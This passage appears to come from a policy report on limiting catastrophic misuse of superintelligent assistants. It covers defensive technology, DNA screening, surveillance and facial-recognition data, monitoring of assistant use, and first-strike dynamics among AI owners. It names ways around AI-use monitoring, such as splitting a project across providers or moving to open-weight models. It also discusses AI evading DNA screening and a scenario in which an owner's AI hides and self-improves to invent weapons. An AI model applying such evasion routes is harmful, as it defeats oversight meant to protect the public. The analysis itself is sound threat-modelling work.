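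The fire example shows that a rich country will pay for protection on this scale for decades, even though many people dislike the fire code. It is much weaker evidence that a country will do so in time, because cities rewrote their codes after fires, and enough people survived each fire to do it. A human attacker with a superintelligent assistant would also look for gaps in the defences, which fire does not do.

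### Defensive acceleration

The best-known programme for building such defences comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He proposed it in a 2023 essay and developed it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, in this case those that protect people more than they help attackers. "Decentralized and democratic" means preferring defences that don't give more power to a central authority.

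Buterin thinks the two halves of the name belong together. Where attack is easy, he expects either repeated catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in charge permanently. Those are the two ways a world of superintelligent assistants could fail to be stable. He also doesn't trust central authorities to keep people safe, noting that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

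*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and the concentration of power, takes up Buterin's idea and makes a similar political argument. It predicts that governments will seize sweeping powers after a disaster, so anyone who values liberty should want to prevent the disaster by other means. It recommends many imperfect layers of defence. If four independent layers each stopped 68 per cent of attacks, about 1 per cent would get through, roughly the hundredfold cut in c that the earlier illustration required.

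Most of these layers create little unchecked power. A filter in a ventilation duct, for example, gives nobody power over the people breathing the air. Some layers require information about individuals, such as who is buying DNA, and these come closer to monitoring people.

### Biology, from the order to the outbreak

A biological attack has to pass through several stages, and different people can act at each one.

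| Layer | What it detects or blocks | Who acts | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Dangerous sequences and suspicious buyers | The seller | Before the DNA ships |
| Wastewater monitoring | Any pathogen that is increasing quickly | Health authorities | After people are infected |
| Clean indoor air | Airborne pathogens, known or unknown | Building owners | All the time, once installed |
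| Masks and home tests | Exposure and infection | Individuals | The same day, if people already own them |
| Vaccines | One particular pathogen | Manufacturers and regulators | Weeks or months later |

The first defence is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A researcher sends a sequence to a company and receives the DNA by post. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026) gives prices as low as 7 to 9 cents per base pair (one letter of the genetic code), so cost no longer keeps many people out. But the company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and ask who the buyer is. An attacker who can't make the DNA must still order it, however much advice an assistant gives.

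Screening of DNA orders in the United States is incomplete. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, says that sellers have no legal duty to screen. It also reports that in recent tests several companies shipped fragments of viruses on the government's list of dangerous agents to home addresses without asking about the buyer. ARI quotes the chief executive of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience as saying that the vast majority of companies are good actors. Their screening helps against careless buyers, but a determined buyer needs to find only one company that doesn't check.

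A bill before the Senate would make gene synthesis screening compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 29 January 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and test orders to check compliance. According to PolicyRisk's tracker page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, it would also cover companies that sell machines for making DNA, and sellers that failed to comply could lose their certification. In July 2026 the tracker still listed the bill as introduced, the first stage of the legislative process.

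Some sellers want such a law. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible firms have already shown that screening is practical. He has a commercial interest, since a mandate would impose the same costs on his less careful rivals. But because those rivals save money by not screening, a voluntary system is unlikely to get them all to do it. Even a perfect American law would not cover sales between foreign sellers and foreign customers.

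DNA synthesis screening now looks mostly for known pathogens. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* argues that screening is falling behind what AI can design, and that the bill doesn't settle how to catch up. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests having AI estimate from the sequence itself whether something could cause a pandemic, which could catch a pathogen nobody has seen before. But a reliable estimator would also help someone design such a pathogen, so DNA sellers would have to guard it closely.

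If an attacker gets past the sellers, the next defence is to detect the outbreak early. Laboratories can test sewage for any genetic material that is becoming more common, without waiting for patients to reach a hospital. If each infected person infects three others about five days later, authorities who are warned ten days sooner face a ninth as many new cases.

Buterin illustrates the later layers with a story set in 2042. The day after scientists identify a new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most people do nothing, because filters and ventilation protect them. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Two months later the pandemic is gone, because 60 per cent of people wore a mask when the tester beeped and stayed at home when infected.

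An example with invented numbers shows how such layers combine. Suppose each carrier of a virus infects three others, and clean air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people follow the advice, and following it prevents 60 per cent of the infections they would have caused, the figure falls by another 36 per cent, to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. Either measure alone would leave the outbreak growing. With the advice but no clean air, the figure would be 1.92, and 100 new cases would become about 250,000 in two months if each round of infection takes five days. With both measures, 100 new cases would fall only to about 61 in that time. For the outbreak to nearly vanish in two months, as in Buterin's story, each carrier would have to infect only about 0.68 others.

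*The Intelligence Curse* gives particular attention to two methods of cleaning air. One puts ultraviolet lamps inside ventilation systems. The other releases triethylene glycol vapour, which the paper describes as safe to breathe and possibly even better at killing pathogens. It compares this work to the filtering and chlorination of water, which ended epidemics of typhoid and cholera. It gives no measurements of how much either method would reduce transmission in ordinary buildings, and a country would need those before installing either one nationwide to make homes safe.

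Nielsen repeats a half-serious observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of what property in San Francisco does, and that both cost very roughly $1,000 a square foot. The comparison suggests an upper limit on the cost of protecting buildings extremely well, and a society that had suffered several engineered epidemics might pay a good part of it.

### Software, from the flaw to the update

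In software, defenders start by looking for flaws in their own programs. One common method is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which cause errors. When the tool finds a possible flaw, someone has to confirm it, write a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. The developer then publishes an update, and every user has to install it.

AI can speed up all the steps before publication. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools for open-source software and now finds potential problems more effectively, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think such tools usually favour defenders, who can search their own systems and repair them before an attack.

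Installing fixes is slower, and attackers can exploit the delay. GLM-5.3, for example, could turn public Firefox fixes into working attacks. A browser can update itself within days, but a water company may have to interrupt service to update the computers that run its pumps, and it may have no staff who know how.

*The Intelligence Curse* suggests that old code of this kind is perhaps the largest single risk from AI-assisted hacking. Competent technology companies will probably repair their own software quickly. For other software, the paper proposes using AI to rewrite old programs from scratch. AI might also make formal verification affordable, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof would rule out whole classes of flaws in advance, so nobody would have to find them one at a time. It would not prevent flaws in the specification or stop an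 employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

Filters can check incoming messages for attacks that work by deceiving people. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model can't determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the sender knows, but the recipient's mail system can detect that a link in it leads to a fake bank. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output.

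### When more effort helps the defender

If attackers and defenders both get superintelligent help, it isn't obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides increase their effort together. They conclude that in several kinds of conflict, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later.

Their model of software flaws is simple enough to work through. A system has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, with neither number above N. Each side finds a random selection, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker is left with the flaws that only the attacker found, and their expected number is

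S = A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra searching mainly gives the attacker more to use. With enough effort, the defender finds nearly all of them. Similarly, half a border wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because an attacker can go around it, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940.

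The model also shows the value of a head start. If defenders have found 90 flaws by the time attackers have found 10, attackers can expect only one of theirs to still work. This is the case for giving defenders the strongest AI models some months before everyone else. Widely shared tools may also help defenders, because two sides that use the same assistant will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours the defender.

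Two of the model's assumptions make the defence look stronger than it is. The first is that no new flaws appear during the search, but people and their assistants write new code all the time. The second is that a flaw becomes useless once the defender has found it. But if a tenth of the world's machines never receive the updates, an attacker can use all 100 flaws against those machines, however good the search was.

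Against some weapons, the defender may never catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, and the ship fires two at each missile, then 1 per cent of the missiles get through. One missile in an attack of 100 reaches the ship, and ten do in an attack of 1,000, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. The ship could avoid this only by filling the sky with interceptors so densely that no path remained open, and they would probably get in each other's way before reaching that density.

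Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future research. Their reasoning suggests that whether extra spending favours the attacker or the defender depends on the kind of defence. Vaccines have to match particular pathogens, and there are too many possible pathogens for defenders to prepare for every one. Clean air has to cover many shared indoor spaces, but their number is limited, and a filter can remove pathogens that nobody has identified. Extra spending on clean air in buildings should therefore eventually favour the defender, at least against diseases that spread mainly through indoor air.

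### Defence has to arrive first

A defence succeeds only if people invent it, pay for it and install it before the matching attack becomes widely available. If those steps take I, P and D years, and the attack will spread in T years, the condition is

I + P + D < T

Superintelligent assistants could greatly shorten I. They would shorten P and D much less, because those depend on budgets, builders and public consent. Nielsen similarly says that institutions build society-wide defences more slowly than technology produces new threats.

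The d/acc programme has long left open how defences would be paid for. In notes on Buterin's 2023 essay, Nielsen observes that Buterin rejects profit as a sufficient guide to what people should build but doesn't say what should correct it. *The Intelligence Curse* calls for governments to fund crash programmes like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines. Buterin later suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give owners a strong reason to secure their computers and laboratories. But liability wouldn't give a small hospital the money to buy expertise, and owners who doubt that a catastrophe will happen have little reason to fear a lawsuit after one.

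Buterin accepts that defence alone may be too slow. The criticism he found most persuasive was that his programme might work over half a century but superintelligence could be only a few years away. If liability isn't enough, he would add a systematic constraint, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed a permission each week. The same permission would apply to every chip, so a regulator couldn't switch off its political opponents' chips and leave others running.

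A deeper objection is that the condition has to hold for every future weapon able to devastate civilisation. Assistants that can invent one new weapon can presumably invent others and help build better assistants, so defenders may face a new problem before they have solved the last. Suppose 20 such weapons are eventually invented, and defenders have an independent 95 per cent chance of being ready for each. Their chance of being ready for all 20 is only 36 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, they would need a 99.7 per cent chance for each weapon.

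The calculation is too pessimistic if one defence works against many weapons. Clean air would protect against many pathogens, so those pathogens shouldn't count as separate tests. Nobody knows whether there are 20 such weapons or none. But the objection shows why good results in software and biology wouldn't be enough. Somebody would still have to watch for weapons outside those two fields, and watch more closely if they were easy to make in a small workshop.

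History gives some reason for optimism. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that people often predict a decisive advantage for attackers and are usually wrong. Part of his evidence is that the rate of deaths in conflict has had no clear long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agrees that the lack of a trend is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defence. The objection seems right. Nuclear missiles made it far easier to destroy a city, but deaths stayed low because governments chose not to fire them. We can't count on the same restraint from an attacker who wants destruction for its own sake.

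### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should rely on defence by building resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and limit damage, and should reject most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They expect restrictions to become increasingly draconian as training gets cheaper, and argue that restrictions also create single points of failure. If thousands of services rely on one company's model, a flaw in it exposes them all. If the model leaks, a society that relied on keeping it secret has no other protection.

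Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the defences needed against terrorists with biological weapons, such as control over dangerous materials, are the same whether or not the terrorists have AI. They think governments have long underinvested in these defences.

However, they are not describing a world of superintelligent assistants. They reject the usual conception of superintelligence because they don't think AI will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. And they concede that, if they are wrong, some of the policies they favour, including the release of open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

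Parts of their case hold without those assumptions. Defenders can search their own systems first however capable the tools become, and a single point of failure is dangerous either way. The reassurance about speed is harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the benefits of electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings. Filters, updates and rewritten control systems would have to spread through similarly slow organisations. But an attack may need only one person with the technology, so attackers don't have to wait for it to spread through the economy.

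## Surveillance and preventive policing

If defences aren't ready in time, the police could still stop an attacker before the attack. People would keep their assistants, and the state would watch closely enough to notice anyone who began preparing for mass destruction. This would lower c in the hazard formula. Surveillance could also work against a weapon nobody had foreseen, as long as the preparations looked suspicious.

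### The high-tech panopticon

The best-known description of such a system is a short vignette in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound all day. As the recordings arrive, AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

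When a program detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that never closes. A "freedom officer" there reviews the video and audio. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

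Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names as a reminder of how people could misuse the system. He includes some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten vote to investigate. In another variant, only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear tags.

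He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, or 38 cents per person per day. He doesn't claim that anyone can do it at that price yet. He thinks the system could save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

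That budget pays for little human attention, so the cost of the system depends heavily on how often the programs raise an alarm. Suppose an officer needs five minutes for each alert, works 1,800 hours a year and costs $20,000 a year. If the programs flag each person once a month, the stations need about 4.4 million officers, who would take up 8 per cent of the budget. Daily flags would require 135 million officers, who would cost more than twice the whole budget.

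Bostrom doesn't recommend building a system of universal surveillance, and his paper doesn't judge whether the arguments for it outweigh those against. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. The online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* described his plan as a supposed cure-all, but after a reader objected, its writer conceded that Bostrom was arguing only "pro tanto". That means the chance of a vulnerable world counts as one reason for surveillance, which other reasons may outweigh.

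### Why ordinary policing may be too weak and too late

Police prevent crime mostly through deterrence. They catch some offenders, courts punish them, and fear of punishment stops others. This doesn't work on people who aren't afraid of being punished, and punishment after an attack that kills billions comes too late. Bostrom points out that even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. A country can survive those failures because each murderer kills few people.

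He therefore wants policing that almost never fails, but only against acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. He does not expect such policing to work against every weapon, but he finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable share of them. Success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the steps are, and whether officers can distinguish them from innocent behaviour.

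The surveillance system may also have to be built before the dangerous invention appears. Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory that publishes a result and a blogger who then explains how anybody could use it for mass destruction. The police might have only days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support. He suggests that states could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that it would then be useful to a future tyrant.

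Superintelligent assistants would probably shorten the warning time further, since a user could ask what a new result made possible without waiting for a blogger to point it out. They could also help the state write the surveillance software. They would do less to speed up the manufacture of 8 billion tags, although most people already carry a phone with a camera and a microphone.

Waiting for proof of the danger could lead to harsher policing later. In his thought experiment about nuclear weapons that are easy to make, Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions a milder policy of barring people under weak suspicion from getting the necessary equipment and materials, which could work if any of these were scarce.

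### Coverage, detection and speed

Preventive policing stops a plot only if the system covers the plotter, detects the plot and gets somebody there in time. If these happen with probabilities k, d and s, the share of otherwise successful plots that the police stop is

share stopped = k × d × s

In the earlier illustration, 1,000 dangerous users would cause an average of five successes over fifty years, and cutting that average a hundredfold would bring the fifty-year risk to about 5 per cent. If k, d and s are each 99 per cent, the police stop 97 per cent of plots and the fifty-year risk is still 14 per cent. All three must be about 99.7 per cent to bring the risk below 5 per cent. If one is 90 per cent and the others are 99, the risk is about 45 per cent.

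The calculation slightly overstates the risk, because a plotter whom the police catch can't try again for some years. Treating the system's failures as random understates it, though, because a plotter can look for places the system doesn't cover and ask an assistant which purchases would seem innocent. But the state would also have superintelligent help with detection.

The speed that s requires depends on the weapon. If growing a pathogen takes three weeks and looks suspicious from the start, an officer who arrives the next day is early enough. If only the last twenty minutes look suspicious, and the police need ten minutes to review the alert and fifteen to arrive, they will be five minutes too late even with a perfect detector. A cyberattack could be over sooner than that, so a program would have to intercept it automatically, cutting people off from their computers before a human has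 looked at the case.

### A million false alarms

Like the classifiers on assistants, a surveillance system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are dangerous, and a detector flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of the harmless users. It would catch 990 dangerous users and miss 10, but it would also flag about a million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be dangerous.

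Bostrom mentions that a frightened government might lock up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Being flagged by this detector would imply a chance of about 0.1 per cent, so it wouldn't justify detention even by that ruthless standard. The ratio of a hundred innocent people to each plotter, which he thinks a terrified public might accept, requires a detector with a tenth as many false alarms:

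| Harmless people wrongly flagged | False alarms among a billion | False alarms per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | about 1,010 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | about 101 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | about 10 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | about 1 |

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and examined only the people the first check flagged, it would flag 980 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. A second program watching the same video would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A visit to the person's home would be less likely to repeat them, but it would be more intrusive.

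The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector runs. Police might manage a million a year, since they could visit that many homes. But a tag monitors people continuously, and if the 0.1 per cent applies to each day, the detector raises a million false alarms every day. A force that can check 100,000 a day would have a backlog of 9 million after ten days, and a new alarm would then wait three months to be checked. Real plotters could finish in that time even though the detector had flagged them.

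Operators can reduce false alarms if they accept missing more cases. POST, the British Parliament's research service for science and technology, says that facial recognition programs score how similar two faces are and report a match when the score is above a threshold that the operator can adjust. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but lets more wanted people pass. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* found that British law did not specify where police forces should set the threshold. In a panopticon, whoever chose the threshold would decide how many innocent people officers questioned and how many plotters they missed.

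### What police cameras do now

Britain has unusually detailed figures on AI-assisted surveillance in public places. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. London's watchlist has about 17,000 people, whose pictures are mostly custody photographs, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. When the system finds a possible match, it alerts officers to approach the person and check.

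The false-alarm rates are far below 0.1 per cent:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| London police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 3 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London | 470,000 | 1 | about 2 |
| London railway stations | over 330,000 | 1 | about 3 |
| Port of Holyhead, November 2025 | about 7,500 | 0 | 0 |

The first row comes from The Straits Times, and the Croydon figures come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes the Holyhead trial. The Home Office had set a target false alert rate of 0.1 per cent, the same rate as in the calculation above, which would have produced seven or eight false alerts among the 7,500 faces scanned. The system produced none, so it did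 better than its target, but the sample is too small to show how much better.

These figures come from the police, and they don't show how many people on the list walked past unnoticed. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved black people, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was so small, but a sample that small can't rule out a real imbalance either.

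London's facial recognition cameras produce many more correct alerts than false ones because wanted people are fairly common among the faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, or about one for every 3,100 faces. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called a trial at railway stations a failure. Its *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the trial produced one false alert and no correct matches. The error rate was still about the same as elsewhere in London.

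At London's error rate, cameras looking for people as rare as one in a million would produce about ten false alerts and at most three correct ones for every 3 million faces. Police could easily check thirteen people. But the cameras would need photographs of the dangerous people, and the main difficulty is that nobody knows who they are. The panopticon depends on recognising intentions, whereas the British trials tested whether a machine can recognise a face.

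The panopticon also depends on officers to judge each alert carefully, and an officer who has come to trust the machine adds little as a second check. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* points to a growing body of research suggesting that live facial recognition changes whom officers regard as suspicious, in ways that weaken human review.

### Effects on crime and on dissent

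The evidence that this surveillance reduces crime is weak. London's police say that facial recognition has led to around 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024, which shows that it helps them find people they are already looking for. They also reported in January 2026 that crime had fallen by 12 per cent around the Croydon cameras, but Computer Weekly noted that the evaluation was still to come. The fall could have other causes, or offenders could have moved a few streets away. The force also gives the technology some credit for fewer murders across London, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, but a citywide fall is even harder to attribute to a few cameras.

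The evidence about dissent is better, and it comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with records of police purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more of it after unrest, so a simple comparison would have made it look as if the technology caused protests. The researchers therefore used weather conditions that make protests more likely for reasons unrelated to the police, and measured whether those conditions led to less unrest where police already had more of the technology.

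An increase of one standard deviation in police AI (a typical difference between places) cut the effect of protest-prone weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras without AI didn't suppress unrest, presumably because somebody still had to watch the recordings. AI that other branches of local government had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just due to some places being richer or better run.

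Beraja and colleagues couldn't assign the technology at random, and in some versions of their analysis the estimate for AI alone is only marginally significant. They also don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But they found that police who bought AI later hired fewer staff, and that more of the new recruits did desk work. This agrees with the argument in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) that AI greatly reduces the money and labour mass surveillance requires. A ruler who needs fewer officers depends on the loyalty of fewer people.

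Surveillance probably suppresses protest more easily than it catches lone attackers. A protest needs many people who act in public and can be frightened off, whereas a determined person can prepare an attack alone. So a state could build a system that is good at controlling its critics but still poor at preventing mass destruction.

The same equipment can serve both purposes. London's police first used live facial recognition at a protest in May 2026, at an anti-immigration march, according to The Straits Times. A month earlier, a court had rejected a challenge from campaigners and a man the system had misidentified. Assistants can also supply some of the tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that ordinary language-model abilities such as sorting texts, mapping social networks and writing code are already part of state surveillance. One of its examples is Russia's Oculus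 project, which detects forbidden material online and helps the authorities monitor those who share it.

### Watching conversations with assistants

A narrower system would monitor only how people use their assistants. Providers already run classifiers and account checks. They would also have to report serious cases to the police, who can visit or arrest a suspect, whereas a provider can only close an account.

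Conversations with an assistant can reveal much more than street video, because a user who wants help with a weapon has to describe at least part of the project. The provider's records matter even more when assistants act by themselves. A surveillance tag around the user's neck might record only one short instruction before a thousand agents do the work in a distant data centre, whereas the provider's records would contain every step.

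The main weakness, as with patches, is that dangerous users can switch to an open-weight model on their own hardware. Bostrom's panopticon would close this gap. He notes that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because the tags would record everything people typed and everything on their screens.

A user could also divide a project among three providers so that none saw enough to be suspicious. The providers could prevent this by pooling their records, but whoever held the combined database could look up what a billion people had asked about their health, their debts and their politics. Providers could reduce that danger by sharing only the few accounts their own monitors had flagged, though this would miss projects that looked harmless on every service.

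### Places, officials and states outside the system

Even a small gap in coverage can raise the risk to the tolerable limit. Suppose the system is perfect everywhere except in one country, which has 10 of the 1,000 dangerous users. The fifty-year risk is then about 5 per cent, the same as with perfect patches that 1 per cent of dangerous users can avoid. If another 40 dangerous users move there to escape surveillance, the risk rises to 22 per cent. Countries that had joined the system would face the same problem with remote areas, ships and districts that the police don't control.

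Exemptions for officials would be another gap. In Bostrom's vignette everybody wears a tag, but real governments would want to exempt weapons laboratories, spies and political leaders, whose conversations are secret. If a million people were exempt and one in a million was dangerous, only one exempt person would be dangerous, but that person might have access to pathogens or military systems. With a 1 in 100 chance of success each year, this official would create a 39 per cent risk over fifty years, which is higher than the risk from 80 ordinary dangerous users.

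People in high office can be dangerous too. Bostrom records that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Monitoring staff would also be a risk, because an officer who watches someone carry out a cheap recipe for mass destruction learns the recipe, and after enough cases thousands of officers might know one. AI reviewers could keep most of this material from human eyes, but people would then have to trust the AI's judgement in the cases where a mistake would matter most.

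Bostrom also calls for strong global governance to deal with states that refuse to join. He argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unwatched, unless it had another almost perfect safeguard. This would apply even to a well-governed state whose constitution protected privacy. He compares such a state to a failed one that shelters pirates and terrorists.

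Domestic surveillance also doesn't address Bostrom's other case, in which powerful states have a strong incentive to strike first. A global institution could address it by ordering all states to disarm and sending inspectors to check. Surveillance might even make such conflicts worse, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

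International agreements have a mixed record. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But decades of effort have brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though everyone accepted that the danger was real and Bostrom estimates that the weapons cost well over $10 trillion. Negotiations can take years, and a country that has agreed may change its mind while others are still deciding.

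Universal surveillance would be harder to agree on than the ozone treaty, because it would cover every home and ministry. Each government would also have to show the others that it was watching its own generals and weapons scientists, and inspectors could hardly confirm this without seeing some of that government's most closely guarded secrets.

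## Restricting the strongest AI to a few hands

If governments can't watch everyone who has a superintelligent assistant, they could limit who gets one. Most people would keep weaker assistants, and the strongest would go to a few people, companies or states. Such a world would not count as stable, because the strongest AI would no longer be widely available, though supporters think it would at least last.

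This option lowers N, the number of people with access, in the hazard formula. But it may raise the other two inputs, because the holders would be people who had sought or received great power, and they would have the best assistants. Suppose 1,000 people have access instead of 1 billion, and each dangerous holder has a 1 in 100 chance of causing devastation in a given year. If one holder in 10,000 is dangerous, the thousand probably include no dangerous holders, and the fifty-year risk is about 4 per cent. If one in 100 is dangerous, the thousand include ten, and the risk is over 99 per cent, as it was with a billion users in the earlier illustration.

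### Rivals who can't afford to wait

The best-developed case for restriction is more about rivalry than terrorism. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment online, made it in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) and *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

Herd imagines that several people or governments own AI systems that obey them and can also design better AI. Nobody manages to stop others from building such systems, so the number of owners grows. Any owner can tell the AI to hide, build automated factories, improve itself and invent weapons until it has a plan that will win. The owners all know this, so each has a reason to act first. A balance among armed people can last because a gun gives its owner a fixed amount of power, but an AI that invents weapons keeps changing how much power each owner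 has. Herd doubts that defences could keep up with every new weapon.

Herd calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Players who meet repeatedly can punish cheating in later rounds, but here the loser may not get another round. The label is probably too strong, because in a prisoner's dilemma attacking is the better choice whatever the others do. Someone who would rather live in peace than rule the world has no reason to attack unless they expect an attack.

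But expecting one doesn't take much. Suppose an owner values peace at 10, ruling alone at 8 and defeat at 0, and a first strike works nine times out of ten. Striking is then worth 7.2 on average. Waiting is worth 10 times the chance that nobody else strikes, so striking becomes the better choice once the chance that somebody else will strike passes 28 per cent. If the owner suspects all rivals equally and independently, this is how much suspicion it takes:

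| Number of rivals | Chance that each one strikes, above which striking first pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 99 | 0.3% |

Each nuclear state today faces eight rivals. With a hundred owners, peace could collapse even if all of them preferred it, because none could be 99.7 per cent sure that each of the others would keep it. The payoffs are invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them. The result supports Herd's conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to rule. Herd thought a handful of governments might survive such a standoff for a while.

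One reader of Herd's 2024 essay noticed a tension between two of its claims. Herd expects the first owner to struggle to stop others from building their own AI, yet he also expects the first attacker to win, and an attack that defeated everyone would stop them from building anything. Herd replied that such an attack could succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so a decent owner would put it off, while a worse one might carry it out.

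It is also unclear how large a lead an attacker would need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that there may be no single decisive improvement in AI. A state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a long lead is hard when spies can steal the model. They say AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, and only the top level would keep out a determined, well-resourced state. To win a war, a state would also have to use its better model to build drones, missiles or factories, which takes time unless robotics improves quickly.

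### What nuclear deterrence depends on

Nuclear states have lived with a similar temptation for decades. They hold back largely because the victim of a first strike could still destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. Suppose a first strike costs I to carry out and disarms the victim with probability π. If it works, the attacker gains a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Striking is better than waiting only if

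V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I set at 1 and D at 100, the prize has to be worth at least this much:

| Chance that the strike disarms the victim | Smallest prize worth striking for |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | about 12 |

A state with submarines that nobody can find keeps π close to zero, so hardly any prize is large enough to justify attacking it. The paper argues that a race to build human-level AI has no such safeguard. The winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. Holding back doesn't make anyone safer either, since the rival may create the same danger anyway.

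This result depends heavily on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a small lead isn't decisive, the loser keeps its missiles and some deterrence survives. Even so, they illustrate the race with a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. This would no longer hold if a joint race were worse than losing to a rival, and they think it might be, because it could end in human extinction.

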